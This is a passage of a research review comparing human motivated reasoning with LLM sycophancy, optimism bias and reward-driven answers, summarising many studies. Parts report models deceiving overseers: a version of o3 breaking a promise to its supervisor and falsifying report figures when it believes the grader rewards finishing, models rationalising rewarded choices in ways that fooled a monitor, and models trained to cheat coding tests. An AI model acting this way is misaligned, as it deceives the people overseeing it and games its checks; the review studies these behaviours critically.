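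The bias disappeared on 15 further questions that stated the probability, such as one about a graduate programme that admits 25% of applicants. Every model repeated the stated figure, as people can in card experiments. A model that copies 25% for one question and works out 75% for the other will always score zero, so this result doesn't show that the other scores measured optimism.

Cho and Koshiyama also tested whether sycophancy could explain the bias. They changed the person in the story from a stranger to "you" or to a close friend asking for advice, and the results for the two models they tested changed by less than 2 points. They conclude that sycophancy isn't the explanation, but this is weak evidence because nobody in the prompts expressed an opinion for the model to agree with. The "you" version also comes closest to giving the model a personal interest in the outcome, and it made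 almost no difference.

In another check, they warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems often overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones, and told it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell by only 3.6 points, from 49.5% to 46.0% after rounding. They compare this drop with the model's score of +10 and conclude that the warning removed about a third of the bias. But the score adds two estimates, so if both fell by 3.6 points, it would fall by about 7. The score is also a poor way to judge the warning, because it wouldn't have changed if GPT-5.4 had followed the warning exactly, by lowering its estimates of success by 5 points and raising its estimates of failure by 5.

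Even with a better score, the design couldn't show that reward training makes models' predictions more hopeful. The design varies whether an outcome is good for the person in the story, but the model gains nothing if a student in the story passes, and its training may never have rewarded it for predicting that students will pass.

### Before and after post-training

To see what post-training contributes, Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 base models with the chat models developers made from them. Each pair shared pretraining but differed in post-training, which is everything developers do afterwards, including supervised fine-tuning and reward training.

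Scores rose by 15 to 41 points for all four Llama models and fell by 6 to 16 points for all five Qwen models. A small Gemma model's score rose by 53.5 points, and a Mistral model's fell by 2.8. So post-training can change a model's stated probabilities a lot, and the direction seems to depend on who did the training.

It is much less clear whether these changes were towards optimism. Llama-3.2-1B's two estimates added up to 66% on average before post-training and 107% afterwards. Its score rose by 41 points, but mainly because its probabilities became more coherent. Llama-3.1-8B became less coherent, with its total going from 102% to 122%. The Qwen models were just as mixed, with Qwen3-14B going from 116% to almost exactly 100% and Qwen3-4B going from about 100% to 85%.

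Some of the base models also gave many answers that the researchers' software couldn't read, because base models often ignore instructions about format. The software could extract a probability from only 58 to 63% of the answers from the two largest Llama base models and 11% from the Mistral base model, compared with at least 91% for the other base models. Cho and Koshiyama say the unreadable Llama answers were not related to whether the question was about success or failure. The Llama result also doesn't depend on the two largest models, since the two smaller Llama models had even bigger increases. The Mistral comparison is missing too many answers to mean much.

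Cho and Koshiyama hypothesize that Llama's scores rose because its developers rewarded helpfulness, and that Qwen's fell because its developers put more weight on truthfulness. They didn't vary the reward to test this. Gemma's score changed the most, and its post-training included imitating a larger model, which can pass on a bias without any reward.

### Repeating political experiments on models

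Other researchers have given models the same materials that psychologists and political scientists used to study motivated reasoning in people. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, repeated four American studies from 2013 to 2016, which had 8,558 participants in total. The studies asked for people's views on:

- a 2007 energy law
- fracking and carbon nanotubes
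- oil drilling and the DREAM Act, an immigration bill
- tax cuts and an education bill

In the energy law study, for example, participants read a summary of the law and, in most conditions, learned which parties supported it. Some expected to justify their party affiliation later, which was meant to give them a directional goal. Others expected to justify their opinion of the law, which was meant to make them aim for accuracy. The first group moved towards their party's position.

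Pate and colleagues gave the same text to ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral and Qwen, including GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They then used Kendall's tau to measure whether support for each policy rose and fell across the conditions as it had among people. Tau is 1 if two sets of results are in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

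The models mostly didn't show the human pattern. Pate and colleagues could calculate 22 correlations for support, which ranged from −0.26 to 0.53, and only three were significantly above zero. GPT-4o mini had the highest correlation, in the energy study, but a negative one in the study of drilling and the DREAM Act. Asking models to explain their reasoning didn't make them more like people. The models matched people somewhat better when rating arguments for and against drilling and the DREAM Act, where most models' correlations with people were about 0.4 to 0.5. They did no better than chance in the other study that asked for such ratings.

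Many models refused to answer, often on the grounds that an AI has no opinions. Only GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B gave enough answers in all four studies, and Claude Haiku 4.5 didn't give enough in any of them.

These results show that the models are poor substitutes for survey participants. They are weaker evidence on whether models reason in a motivated way, because the experiments may never have given the models a motive. Having to justify being a Democrat reminds a person of a real party loyalty, which a model doesn't have. The studies also mainly measured support for policies, which can change without any change in factual beliefs.

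Pate and colleagues repeated the fracking and nanotube study with models given profiles that included a party, age and income, which partly addressed the models' lack of loyalty. The correlations with people's responses stayed below 0.24. However, the models in the original test had supported both technologies in nearly every condition, which left little variation to compare with the human results.

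### Models that play partisans

When researchers tell a model to be a partisan, its judgements can change in ways that look much more human. Borah, Houalla and Mihalcea (2025), in *Mind the (Belief) Gap*, told three models, including Llama 3 70B and GPT-3.5, to assume they were Democrats or Republicans. They put four copies with the same party into a group and asked whether a political news claim was true. The copies gave a first answer, tried to persuade one another, were told to be open to the others' views and then answered again. Their final answers were less accurate than their first ones. (One round told them to argue for their own answer, so persuasion as well as party loyalty may have lowered their accuracy.)

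Borah and colleagues then tested whether political loyalty affected a task unrelated to politics. The model had to decide whether sentences contained a "Merlin" pattern, which was a random label. It first saw several advisers' answers and political views. Some advisers shared 80% of its political views but were right about the pattern only half the time, while others shared 20% of its views and were right 80% of the time. When the model had to choose between these two kinds, it picked the like-minded adviser at least 70% of the time. People behaved similarly in the experiment this one was based on.

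Giving a model a political role affects its answers much more on some tasks than on others. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) found that Llama-3.1-8B labelled more posts as hate speech when it played someone on the left, whichever side the posts attacked. Some other models were more protective of their assigned side. But *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection* (2025) found that models playing people with different politics mostly agreed about which content was hateful.

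Giving a model a role doesn't necessarily make it resist other people's opinions either. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave five models political roles and then had users express opinions about policy. The roles changed the models' starting positions but had little effect on how far the users' opinions moved the models. A committed partisan, by contrast, would presumably be harder to move away from their own side than towards it.

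### Imitation or reward?

Models that play partisans may just be imitating how partisans write. Pretraining includes a huge amount of text by people defending their own side, so a model told that it is a Republican can predict what a Republican might say next without having any motive to favor the Republican answer.

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) describes how this could work in people as well as models. Suppose a strong supporter of gun control sees data suggesting that a gun ban failed. Their identity makes some thoughts more likely to come next, such as "everyone knows gun control works", and these lead them to conclude that the data must really show the ban succeeded. This looks like motivated reasoning, but each step only continues a familiar pattern.

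Imitation can also produce errors that no motive would explain. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023) reports that ChatGPT-3.5 scored 33% lower on reasoning tests when it played a physically disabled person than when it played an able-bodied one. Disabled people have no reason to want wrong answers, and the model was apparently repeating stereotypes about them. A drop in accuracy after a model takes on a role is therefore not by itself evidence of motivated reasoning.

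Some biases could come from either human text or human ratings. Liu and Kirshner, in *The Futures Too Bright*, found that GPT-4 was too optimistic in forecasts about individual people, but less so when told the same data was about something non-human. Writers may be more encouraging about people than about things, and GPT-4 may have learned this from their text. Or raters may have preferred encouraging answers about people. GPT-4 was trained on both text and ratings, so its answers alone can't show which source the bias came from.

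Comparing base models with their trained versions should help separate the two explanations. In OptimismBench, six of the 11 base models had positive scores and five had negative scores, although all had learned from large amounts of human writing. Cho and Koshiyama also found that scores varied far less between languages than between models, even though human writing is more positive in some languages than in others. Both results are only weak evidence against simple imitation of cheerful text, because the score doesn't measure cheerfulness.

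*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes some biases, such as choosing the first option in a list, to training methods like RLHF, but it doesn't compare models before and after that training. It cites a study by Itzhak and colleagues that found that training models to follow instructions strengthened certain biases.

A third possibility is that an apparent bias is a sensible way to learn. *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (2024) found that models choosing between options learned more from results that were better than expected than from results that were worse. This happened only when the prompt implied that the model was making the choices, and it reversed for options the model hadn't chosen. In simulations, artificial agents trained to do well at the same kind of task showed the same asymmetry, which suggests that it was a good strategy there, even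 though it looks like a preference for good news about one's own decisions.

Imitation and reward can also work together. A model could learn to give hopeful or partisan answers from human text, and RLHF could then make those answers more common because raters liked them. To measure how much reward adds, researchers would have to train copies of the same base model and vary only the reward.

### A marked-card test for models

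*Investigating Motivated Inference in Large Language Models*, by Yongsatianchot and Marsella, is the closest thing to a marked-card experiment on models. The researchers varied how desirable an outcome was, and how uncertain the information about it was, in games of chance, natural disasters and sports. In their first experiment, only two models showed wishful thinking, and only when they were judging sports while playing a character. People's likelihood judgements are also more biased for contests than for games of chance. But because the models were playing characters, they may have been imitating hopeful fans.

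A better test would give the model a stake of its own. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) offers one way, telling a model that the tokens it wins will determine how much extra computing power it receives. That study measured how models gamble, not what they expect to happen, but researchers could attach the same stakes to a card. They would also need to check that the model treats the outcome as good. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), models readily rated how good or bad it would feel to win or lose £20. Such ratings could serve as a rough check, although they may only reflect how people write about money.

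Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident about its chances of completing a task. A model could misjudge its abilities without any preference for success, so this overconfidence may not be wishful thinking. A test for wishful thinking should therefore choose the favoured outcome at random.

The test should ask some copies of the model which card will come up and others how likely each card is, because people's wishes affect the first answer more than the second. It should also reward accuracy separately from any reward that depends on the card. *Wishful thinking* (Mayraz, 2011) did this with people who predicted the future price of an asset. They all earned a bonus for accuracy. Some also earned more the higher the price was, and the others earned more the lower it was.

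A test that only changes the prompt would still provide little evidence about reward training, and the human design doesn't transfer directly to training. In the card experiments, people receive the prize when the winning card comes up, whatever they predicted. Suppose a model predicts the same draw eight times, saying "picture" five times and "no picture" three times, and a picture comes up. If a correct prediction earns 1 point, the average is 0.625, so the correct answers score 0.375 above average and the wrong ones 0.625 below. Now suppose every answer also gets 5 points because the picture came up. The scores become 6 and 5, and the average becomes 5.625, but the differences from the average stay the same. The prize would therefore have no effect on training with an algorithm such as GRPO, which learns only from these differences.

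Reward can push a model towards one answer only if it depends on what the model says. Researchers could train two copies of a base model on identical decks, giving one a small bonus for predicting a picture and the other the same bonus for predicting no picture. The copies would probably learn to make different predictions, but that would show only that the bonus worked. Researchers would learn more by then giving both copies new decks without any bonus and asking them for probabilities and bets as well as predictions. If reward biases models the way wishes bias people, the copies should disagree most when about half the cards have pictures, and hardly at all when 90% do.

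No published experiment seems to have done all of this. Liang and colleagues studied shopping conversations in which the assistant's information varied but the reward stayed the same, and they had no second model trained to favour the opposite claim. Bottman and Oblomkov changed the reward and kept the puzzles the same, but they compared verdicts, which are more like predictions than likelihood judgements.

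## Does reward change the belief, the reasoning or only the report?

When reward leads a model to give a false answer, the model may have come to believe it, may have argued itself into it, or may only be reporting it. Political scientists have had the same trouble telling these apart in people. *You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) describes an American survey from 1988, when unemployment had fallen from 7.1% to 5.5% in eight years under Ronald Reagan, a Republican. More than 80% of strong Republicans said that unemployment had improved, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did. The Democrats may have believed that unemployment was no better, or they may not have wanted to give Reagan the credit.

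### Paying partisans for the right answer

If partisans know the facts but choose answers that favor their side, they should disagree less when correct answers earn money. Prior and colleagues tested this in national surveys in 2004 and 2008 that asked about topics such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt. A randomly chosen group earned $1 for each correct answer in the first survey and $2 in the second. Time limits made it hard to look up the answers.

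Partisan bias here is the percentage of answers that erred in favour of the respondent's party minus the percentage that erred against it. Without payment, the figures were 39.6% and 28.1%, a bias of 11.5 points. Paying respondents a dollar or two cut the bias by almost half, to 6.1 points.

Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, paid people small amounts for correct answers and also for answering "don't know". Without the second payment, someone who doesn't know a figure has to guess, and may as well guess in favour of their own party. The payments sharply reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers.

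In 2008, Prior and colleagues also asked a third group, in red letters and without offering money, to answer as accurately as they could. This group's results complicate the obvious conclusion that many partisans had been insincere. The table shows how each kind of answer changed.

| Group in 2008 | Errors favouring own party (%) | Correct (%) | Errors against own party (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 38.3 | 33.2 | 28.4 |
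| Request for accuracy | 34.9 | 33.5 | 31.6 |
| $2 per correct answer | 34.1 | 35.7 | 30.3 |

The request reduced bias about as much as the money did, but it hardly produced any more correct answers. If people had known the truth and hidden it, the request should have brought it out. Instead, they made fewer errors that favoured their party and more that didn't. (These are small changes in a noisy survey, and payment did raise the share of correct answers by 5.7 points in 2004.)

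Prior and colleagues describe a process that would explain this. A Democrat who doesn't know the unemployment rate may reason that a Republican is in the White House, so it must be high. When accuracy matters more, the same person may notice that this is a poor rule and drop it, or even overcorrect. On this account, payment changes how people reason as well as how honestly they report their answer.

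There is also evidence for hidden knowledge. Accuracy incentives greatly reduced bias among people who knew a lot about politics, who were the most likely to remember the right figure, but made no difference among those who knew little. Both explanations probably apply.

Paying people for correct answers doesn't always reveal what they believe. A Democrat who distrusts the official unemployment figure might still give it for $2, because that is the answer the researchers will mark as correct. And the bias that remains when people are paid needn't be motivated, since Democrats and Republicans follow different news and may have learned different things.

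### Debaters who persuade themselves

People choose their political party partly because of what they already believe, so it is hard to tell how party loyalty changes their beliefs. Debating competitions avoid this problem because the organisers assign sides at random. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) asked experienced debaters at international competitions about facts relevant to the motion. The debaters' factual beliefs shifted towards their assigned side, and they became more confident in its case.

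The shift was smaller than in laboratory experiments, but it persisted after participants spent an hour hearing the other side's arguments. It also persisted when the payment for accuracy was ten times higher, so insincerity is an unlikely explanation.

Debaters who spend their preparation time collecting arguments for one side will have more arguments for that side. They know that their side was assigned at random and that their search was one-sided, but they apparently don't allow for this enough, much as Kunda's student doesn't notice having searched only for memories of success. In this case, an incentive to argue for a conclusion seems to change what people believe.

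### Models that defend a trained choice

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, gave a model something like an assigned side. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to favour one kind of answer, and then told it to follow principles that favoured the opposite. There were five settings, built from three sets of questions:

- harmful requests, where training rewarded the model for complying and the later instructions stressed safety
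- choices between a safe, middling outcome and a gamble, with one training run for each preference
- choices between a smaller payoff now and a larger one later, again with one run for each

For each question, the model wrote 16 answers with its reasoning. Howe and Carroll then trained it to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest. They went through the questions ten times this way, and after each round they gave the model new questions with the opposing principles.

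As training went on, the models increasingly ignored the principles and gave the rewarded answers, and their reasoning began to explain the principles away. One model argued that writing a racist essay would be good for society because it would anger people into fighting racism.

Howe and Carroll measured this by having a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, score the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). The scores rose in all five settings. One of the researchers also scored 50 examples by hand. These scores matched the model's exactly in 27 cases and were within one point in 46, but in one case the two were at opposite ends of the scale. This is good agreement, but all 50 examples came from one round of training in one setting.

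The best part of the design is the paired runs, in which two copies of the same model saw the same kinds of gamble and each learned to defend whichever choice had been rewarded. The questions can't have favoured both answers, so the difference must come from the training. The models had also never seen the opposing principles during training. They learned their choices from reward, but made excuses for them without being rewarded for doing so.

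It is less clear how much this resembles human motivated reasoning. In the four settings about gambles and delays, the prompt asked the model for the response it thought correct before asking it to go through the principles. A model that has to comment on each principle after committing to an answer will almost inevitably justify that answer. Howe and Carroll reply that the model can see from the start that it will have to follow the principles. They also tried simply telling the models to follow the principles, and motivated reasoning usually still increased, though less smoothly.

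They did not test whether the reasoning affected the answer, for instance by replacing it with an even-handed argument. The reasoning may have led the models to the trained choice, as a debater's preparation seems to, or it may have had no effect on the choice. Either way, it could mislead a reader. A small automated monitor rejected some answers when it saw them alone but approved them when it also saw the reasoning.

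The experiment also provides little evidence about credences, because choosing between a smaller sum now and a larger one later is mostly a matter of preference. A model could argue for either choice without changing its beliefs about any fact.

### When does a model settle on the answer?

If a model picks its answer before it starts reasoning, its reasoning is a rationalisation. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked for signs of this inside three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They asked the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's suggestion, an earlier answer that the prompt attributed to the model, or a tag marking one option as correct.

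The researchers classed a response as motivated if the model chose the hinted option but had chosen a different one without the hint. They excluded responses whose reasoning mentioned the hint. They then trained probes on the model's activations after it had read the prompt but before it wrote anything. These probes predicted which responses would be motivated with an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.82, where guessing would give 0.5. Probes applied after the reasoning detected motivated responses better than GPT-5 nano, a language model that could read all of the reasoning.

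A probe could make these predictions just by detecting that the model is unsure of the answer, since an unsure model is more likely to take a hint. The predictions therefore don't establish that the models had already decided. The label "motivated" also covers some reasonable behaviour. A model that is unsure of the answer and is told that an expert favours B should probably move towards B. Its fault is leaving the expert out of its explanation. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features their probes rely on and whether those features cause the switch.

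The models followed hints least often on algebra problems and much more often on common-sense questions. People's wishes similarly have more influence when the evidence is evenly balanced, though a model can also check an algebra answer in a way that it can't check a common-sense one.

In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) argues that a model's agreement with the user develops during its reasoning. He tested four reasoning models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on school science questions that each model could usually answer. The user talked about their life and their uncertainty about the topic, then asked the question and suggested a wrong answer.

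To find the sentences that mattered, Duszenko restarted the model's reasoning at each sentence boundary and let it finish 20 times. The importance of a sentence is

(share of correct answers when restarting before it) − (share when restarting after it).

If 16 of 20 continuations are correct when the model restarts just before a sentence, but only 4 of 20 when it restarts just after, the sentence has an importance of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Duszenko calls a sentence a sycophantic anchor if its importance is at least 0.5.

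In one conversation, the user said that a tsunami had destroyed their grandmother's village, then suggested tidal waves as the answer to a question about the edges of tectonic plates. The model reasoned correctly at first, but in its fifth sentence it mentioned the village and leaned towards the user's answer, and the log-odds of the right answer fell from 5.4 to −2.4. If these are natural logarithms, the odds went from about 220 to 1 in favour of the right answer to 11 to 1 against.

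In the Llama-based model, 87% of the sycophantic responses contained at least one strong anchor of either kind, compared with 13% of the correct responses. The sycophantic anchors tended to come early, about 5 to 15% of the way through the reasoning. Duszenko takes this to mean that correct reasoning is spread over many steps while sycophancy depends on a few. But part of the contrast could be a ceiling effect, because a model that is already 80% likely to reach the right answer can't become 50 points more accurate after one sentence.

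These restarts are better evidence about the role of reasoning than anything in Howe and Carroll's experiment, because they show that what the model writes early changes its answer. If the model had fixed its answer beforehand, one sentence shouldn't make so much difference.

Duszenko also reports that probes at the end of the prompt were only 55 to 68% accurate, compared with 73 to 78% at the anchors, and concludes that the prompt does not determine sycophancy. His study and the earlier one disagree less than their conclusions suggest. An accuracy of 68% is well above the 50% expected from guessing. Mirtaheri and Belkin also used more flexible probes, trained them on thousands of questions, and had them predict whether the final answer would change, whereas Duszenko's probes had to distinguish kinds of sentence. A model could easily lean weakly towards the user at first and commit only after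 a few sentences.

Neither study varied the reward. Three of Duszenko's four models learned to reason by imitating another model, and he didn't compare any of them with an earlier version. The results show how models can come to agree with a hint or a user, but they don't show that reward training caused this.

### One kind of sycophancy or several?

A single probe could detect all sycophancy only if models represented all of it in the same way. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared giving in on facts with giving in on opinions. In the factual conversations, the model had corrected a false claim and the user pushed back. In the opinion conversations, the model had taken a neutral position on the user's opinion. They trained probes on one kind of conversation and tested them on both.

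| Model | Probe trained on | AUROC on facts | AUROC on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Opinions | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Facts | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinions | 0.70 | 0.92 |

In Gemma, a probe trained on either facts or opinions also worked well on the other. In Llama, probes lost much of their accuracy when switched this way, and the one trained on facts did only slightly better than chance on opinions.

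Baez and colleagues then tried steering the models' behaviour by adding directions to their activations. In Llama, a direction found from opinions changed how often the model gave in on opinions by 59 percentage points, while the other kind had much less effect. A single combined direction could reduce opinion sycophancy to 14% before the answers became too poor to use, and two separate directions reduced it to 7%.

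Other researchers divide sycophancy by its apparent purpose. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, used prompts to give a Gemma-2 model personalities that would agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. Another language model identified the type from the text of the answers only 57.8% of the time, but simple probes on Gemma's activations from a middle layer onwards separated the types perfectly.

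The probes could have separated the types of agreement perfectly by recognising the personality descriptions, because each type had its own description in the prompt. Jain and colleagues therefore also created situations that invited each type of agreement without describing a personality, and probes still separated them with 96.7% accuracy. But those situations also differed in content, which the probes could have detected instead. Probes trained with the personality prompts transferred poorly to the situations until the researchers corrected for an overall shift in the activations, and even then their accuracy was only 81.7%.

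When Jain and colleagues removed the directions they had found, the model's output changed by less than 7%. The model contained the information, but its output depended little on that particular copy.

### What a probe shows about belief

A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain information that predicts some label, but the label is often something other than belief. Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes predict whether a model changes its answer. Baez and colleagues' probes detect that a model has given in, using activations from the end of the response in which it did so. Either result could occur whether the model's credence in the right answer stayed the same or it changed its mind completely.

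A model can also hold information without accepting it, just as people can remember a claim they disagree with. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained further probes to read which option the hint had named. When a Qwen model was given an expert's hint on general-knowledge questions, the probes were 99% accurate at the start of the reasoning. In the middle, their accuracy fell towards the 25% expected from guessing, then rose to 95% near the end. Probes could recover the hinted option even when the model rejected it.

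Steering gives somewhat better evidence, because it shows that changing the activations changes the answer. But a model that agrees less often after steering may have a corrected view of the facts or only a weaker tendency to say "you're right". To tell these apart, researchers would have to show that the same internal state also controls the model's answers to neutral questions, its bets and its decisions about the same fact.

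### Models that act on what they think the grader rewards

Paying partisans changes what they expect an answer to earn, but not the facts. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) similarly changed what a model believed about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers in training, and measured how its behaviour changed.

The researchers trained the models on invented documents, such as memos and news articles, that treated the grader's preferences as established fact. They didn't put the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might have disbelieved them or recognised a test. One copy of a model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Another copy learned the reverse. The grader and the leadership had to want different things because a model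 trained only on the grader's preferences might have assumed that its developers shared them. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how any model had responded, so the models had no behaviour to copy.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a reinforcement learning run to improve capabilities, with no safety training. In the main test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, then faced a coding task it could finish only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise, with odds ratios calculated from the percentages.

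| Version of o3 | Believes grader rewards finishing (%) | Believes grader rewards honesty (%) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 | 2 |
| Late | 87 | 9 | 68 |

The late version had already broken the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to deceive. It nearly stopped breaking the promise once it believed that honesty was rewarded. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model came under pressure to falsify figures in a regulatory report.

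Later versions of a model might side with the grader more often only because they are better at absorbing documents. Højmark and colleagues tested this explanation using harmless questions of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and other pairs of authorities, such as users and European law. Better absorption should have changed how the models responded to conflicts with or without the grader. Over the training run, the models sided increasingly with the grader, but their response to conflicts that didn't involve it changed comparatively little.

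They also tested two models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. This training raised the average effect of the grader's supposed preference on one style choice from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Because this test compares each model with its own retrained copy, it is more direct evidence that reward can make a model more responsive to a grader's supposed preferences.

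#### Is this strategic reporting?

In at least some cases, reward seems to change only the report. In one example that the researchers selected, the late version of o3 recalled that leadership forbids breaking a commitment, worked out that its tests would fail if it kept its word, described what it was about to do as "explicit deception", and then gave its supervisor a false statement. This didn't require any change in its beliefs about the world, and its reasoning was frank.

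But a promise is not a belief report. The falsified figures are closer, since the model asserts something that its own information contradicts, but even there nobody asked it for a probability. The experiment shows that whether a model behaves honestly can depend on the reward it expects, which is reason to suspect that its stated credences might too. The evidence also comes from a single training run, the versions tested are not the one that OpenAI released, and training on invented documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs.

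Sycophancy looks less strategic. In an experiment by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, telling models that only an independent grader would see their answers made little difference to how sycophantic they were. One explanation is that ordinary sycophancy is a habit, while o3 was acting strategically on tasks that resembled its training. Another is that the models didn't believe the statement about the grader, a problem Højmark and colleagues used invented documents to avoid. Repeating the sycophancy test with their method would help to decide between these explanations.

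### Which of the three does reward change?

The strongest evidence is that reward changes the report. The late version of o3 made promises it had already planned to break, and reward training led Liang and colleagues' shopping assistants to contradict the product information they had been given. In people, a small payment or a polite request for correct answers removes much of the partisan bias in answers about the economy, though some of that improvement comes from more careful guessing.

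Reward can also change the reasoning. Howe and Carroll showed this most directly, by rewarding opposite choices and getting opposite justifications. It is still unclear whether those justifications influenced the choices. Duszenko's restarts make it plausible that they did, because a few sentences were enough to lead his models to an answer they would usually have rejected, but he studied pressure from users, not the effects of reward.

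There is much less evidence that reward changes a model's credences. Having to argue for one side can change people's credences, as it did for the debaters, even when they earn money for accuracy. The closest evidence for models is Bottman and Oblomkov's finding that probe scores moved towards the false answer in models that had learned to bluff. The models' credences may have partly shifted, or the probe may have picked up what the model was about to say.

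## Which debiasing methods work on people, and do they work on models?

Asking people to be fair, or warning them that they are probably biased, usually does little to improve their judgements. Psychologists have had more success by making people think of reasons against their own view. They have also changed the order of questions, averaged several estimates, trained forecasters and asked outsiders to judge instead. (Paying for accuracy and asking for likelihoods instead of predictions can help too, though only under some conditions.)

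Researchers can give most of these methods to models as prompts. But few of the tests on models measured sycophancy or wishful thinking. Most measured forecasting accuracy or other biases, such as being influenced by an irrelevant number, so they provide only a little evidence about distortions that come from reward.

### Considering the opposite

People tend to accept evidence that suits their view and find fault with evidence that doesn't. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) attributed this to a failure to think of possibilities that conflict with one's current beliefs. In one experiment, people judged new evidence on social issues, and in the other they tested an impression of someone's personality. The researchers prompted them to consider the opposite, either with explicit instructions or with materials that made the opposite possibility more obvious. Both kinds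 of prompt corrected the bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

The closest test on models is *SWAY* (2026), which took debatable questions and added a user's assumption in favour of one answer. One remedy was a plain instruction to resist the user's influence. The other showed the model ten worked examples, in which the reasoning went through five steps:

1. identify what the user's assumption suggests
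2. consider what the answer would be under the opposite assumption
3. reason from general knowledge
4. state the answer one would give if the user had assumed nothing
5. weigh both possibilities and answer

The worked examples significantly reduced sycophancy, but only the second step involves considering the opposite. The fourth is an instruction to ignore the user, which alone might explain the reduction. Because the questions were debatable, a smaller shift shows that the user's wording had less influence but doesn't show that the answers became more accurate.

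Prompts against sycophancy often mix an appeal for fairness with a request for counter-arguments. In their work on in-context updating, Shapira and colleagues used a baseline prompt that instructs the model to put truthfulness above approval and to point out missing evidence and stronger alternative interpretations. Researchers need to test such prompts on users who are right as well as users who are wrong, because a model that just disagreed more often would also look less sycophantic.

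Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested similar advice on forecasts. They gave four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 100 yes-or-no questions whose answers became known in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. They compared 37 modified prompts with a plain request for a probability. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The models averaged between 0.208 and 0.227. The table shows how much some of the prompts changed the score.

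| Advice in the prompt | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Say how often the event would happen in 100 similar cases | −0.014 |
| Start from the historical frequency of similar events | −0.011 |
| List pros and cons | −0.009 |
| Imagine that the event has happened, then that it hasn't, and explain each | −0.008 |
| Be cautious of overconfidence | 0.000 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |
| Propose, evaluate and select an answer | +0.033 |

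Only the last two changes had statistically significant effects in the main analysis, and both made the forecasts worse. Listing pros and cons, the closest thing here to considering the opposite, may have helped slightly or not at all. The models are old now, but a second study that included o1, an early reasoning model, also found no prompt that reliably helped.

This is weak evidence against "consider the opposite" as a way to reduce bias. The questions gave the models no reason to favour one side, so their forecasts had no such bias for the method to correct.

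The method seems to work on people by bringing to mind evidence they have but neglect, and it could work similarly on a model. In Duszenko's experiments, a single sentence could turn a model towards the user's mistake, so having the model write a counter-argument early might turn it back. This wouldn't help a model that lacks the relevant knowledge, since it would have no good counter-argument to write.

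### Listing the weaknesses in one's own case

The most striking success with people comes from a mock lawsuit in *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997). In the study, 98 business students negotiated in pairs over a road accident, one as a plaintiff suing for $100,000 and the other as the defendant. Both read the same 27 pages of evidence and knew that a judge had read them too. If they didn't settle within 30 minutes, the plaintiff would get the amount the judge had awarded. The students didn't know that this was $30,560. Each side also lost $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a settlement.

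Before negotiating, the students guessed the judge's award, and they earned money or marks for a close guess. In the control group, plaintiffs guessed $21,783 more than defendants on average. The researchers first asked the other pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case, and the gap in those pairs was $4,676, too small to distinguish from zero. Nine of the 26 control pairs failed to settle, compared with one of the 23 pairs that had listed their weaknesses.

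Merely telling people about the bias had done nothing in the researchers' earlier work. Disputants who heard about it expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think that they themselves were immune. (The request to list weaknesses also began with a warning that disputants tend to overlook them. Since the warning was useless alone, the listing presumably made the difference.)

Reminding law students to be neutral didn't clearly reduce their bias either. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, randomly assigned 391 of them to argue for one side in a mock Supreme Court case or to play a judge. Afterwards, about 50% of those who had argued for the petitioner predicted a win for the petitioner, compared with about 20% of those who had argued against. Spamann reminded some students that they were no longer advocates and that he wanted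 their opinion as "a neutral, sober observer". The gap was 26 points with the reminder and 31 without it. This difference was not significant, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a useful effect.

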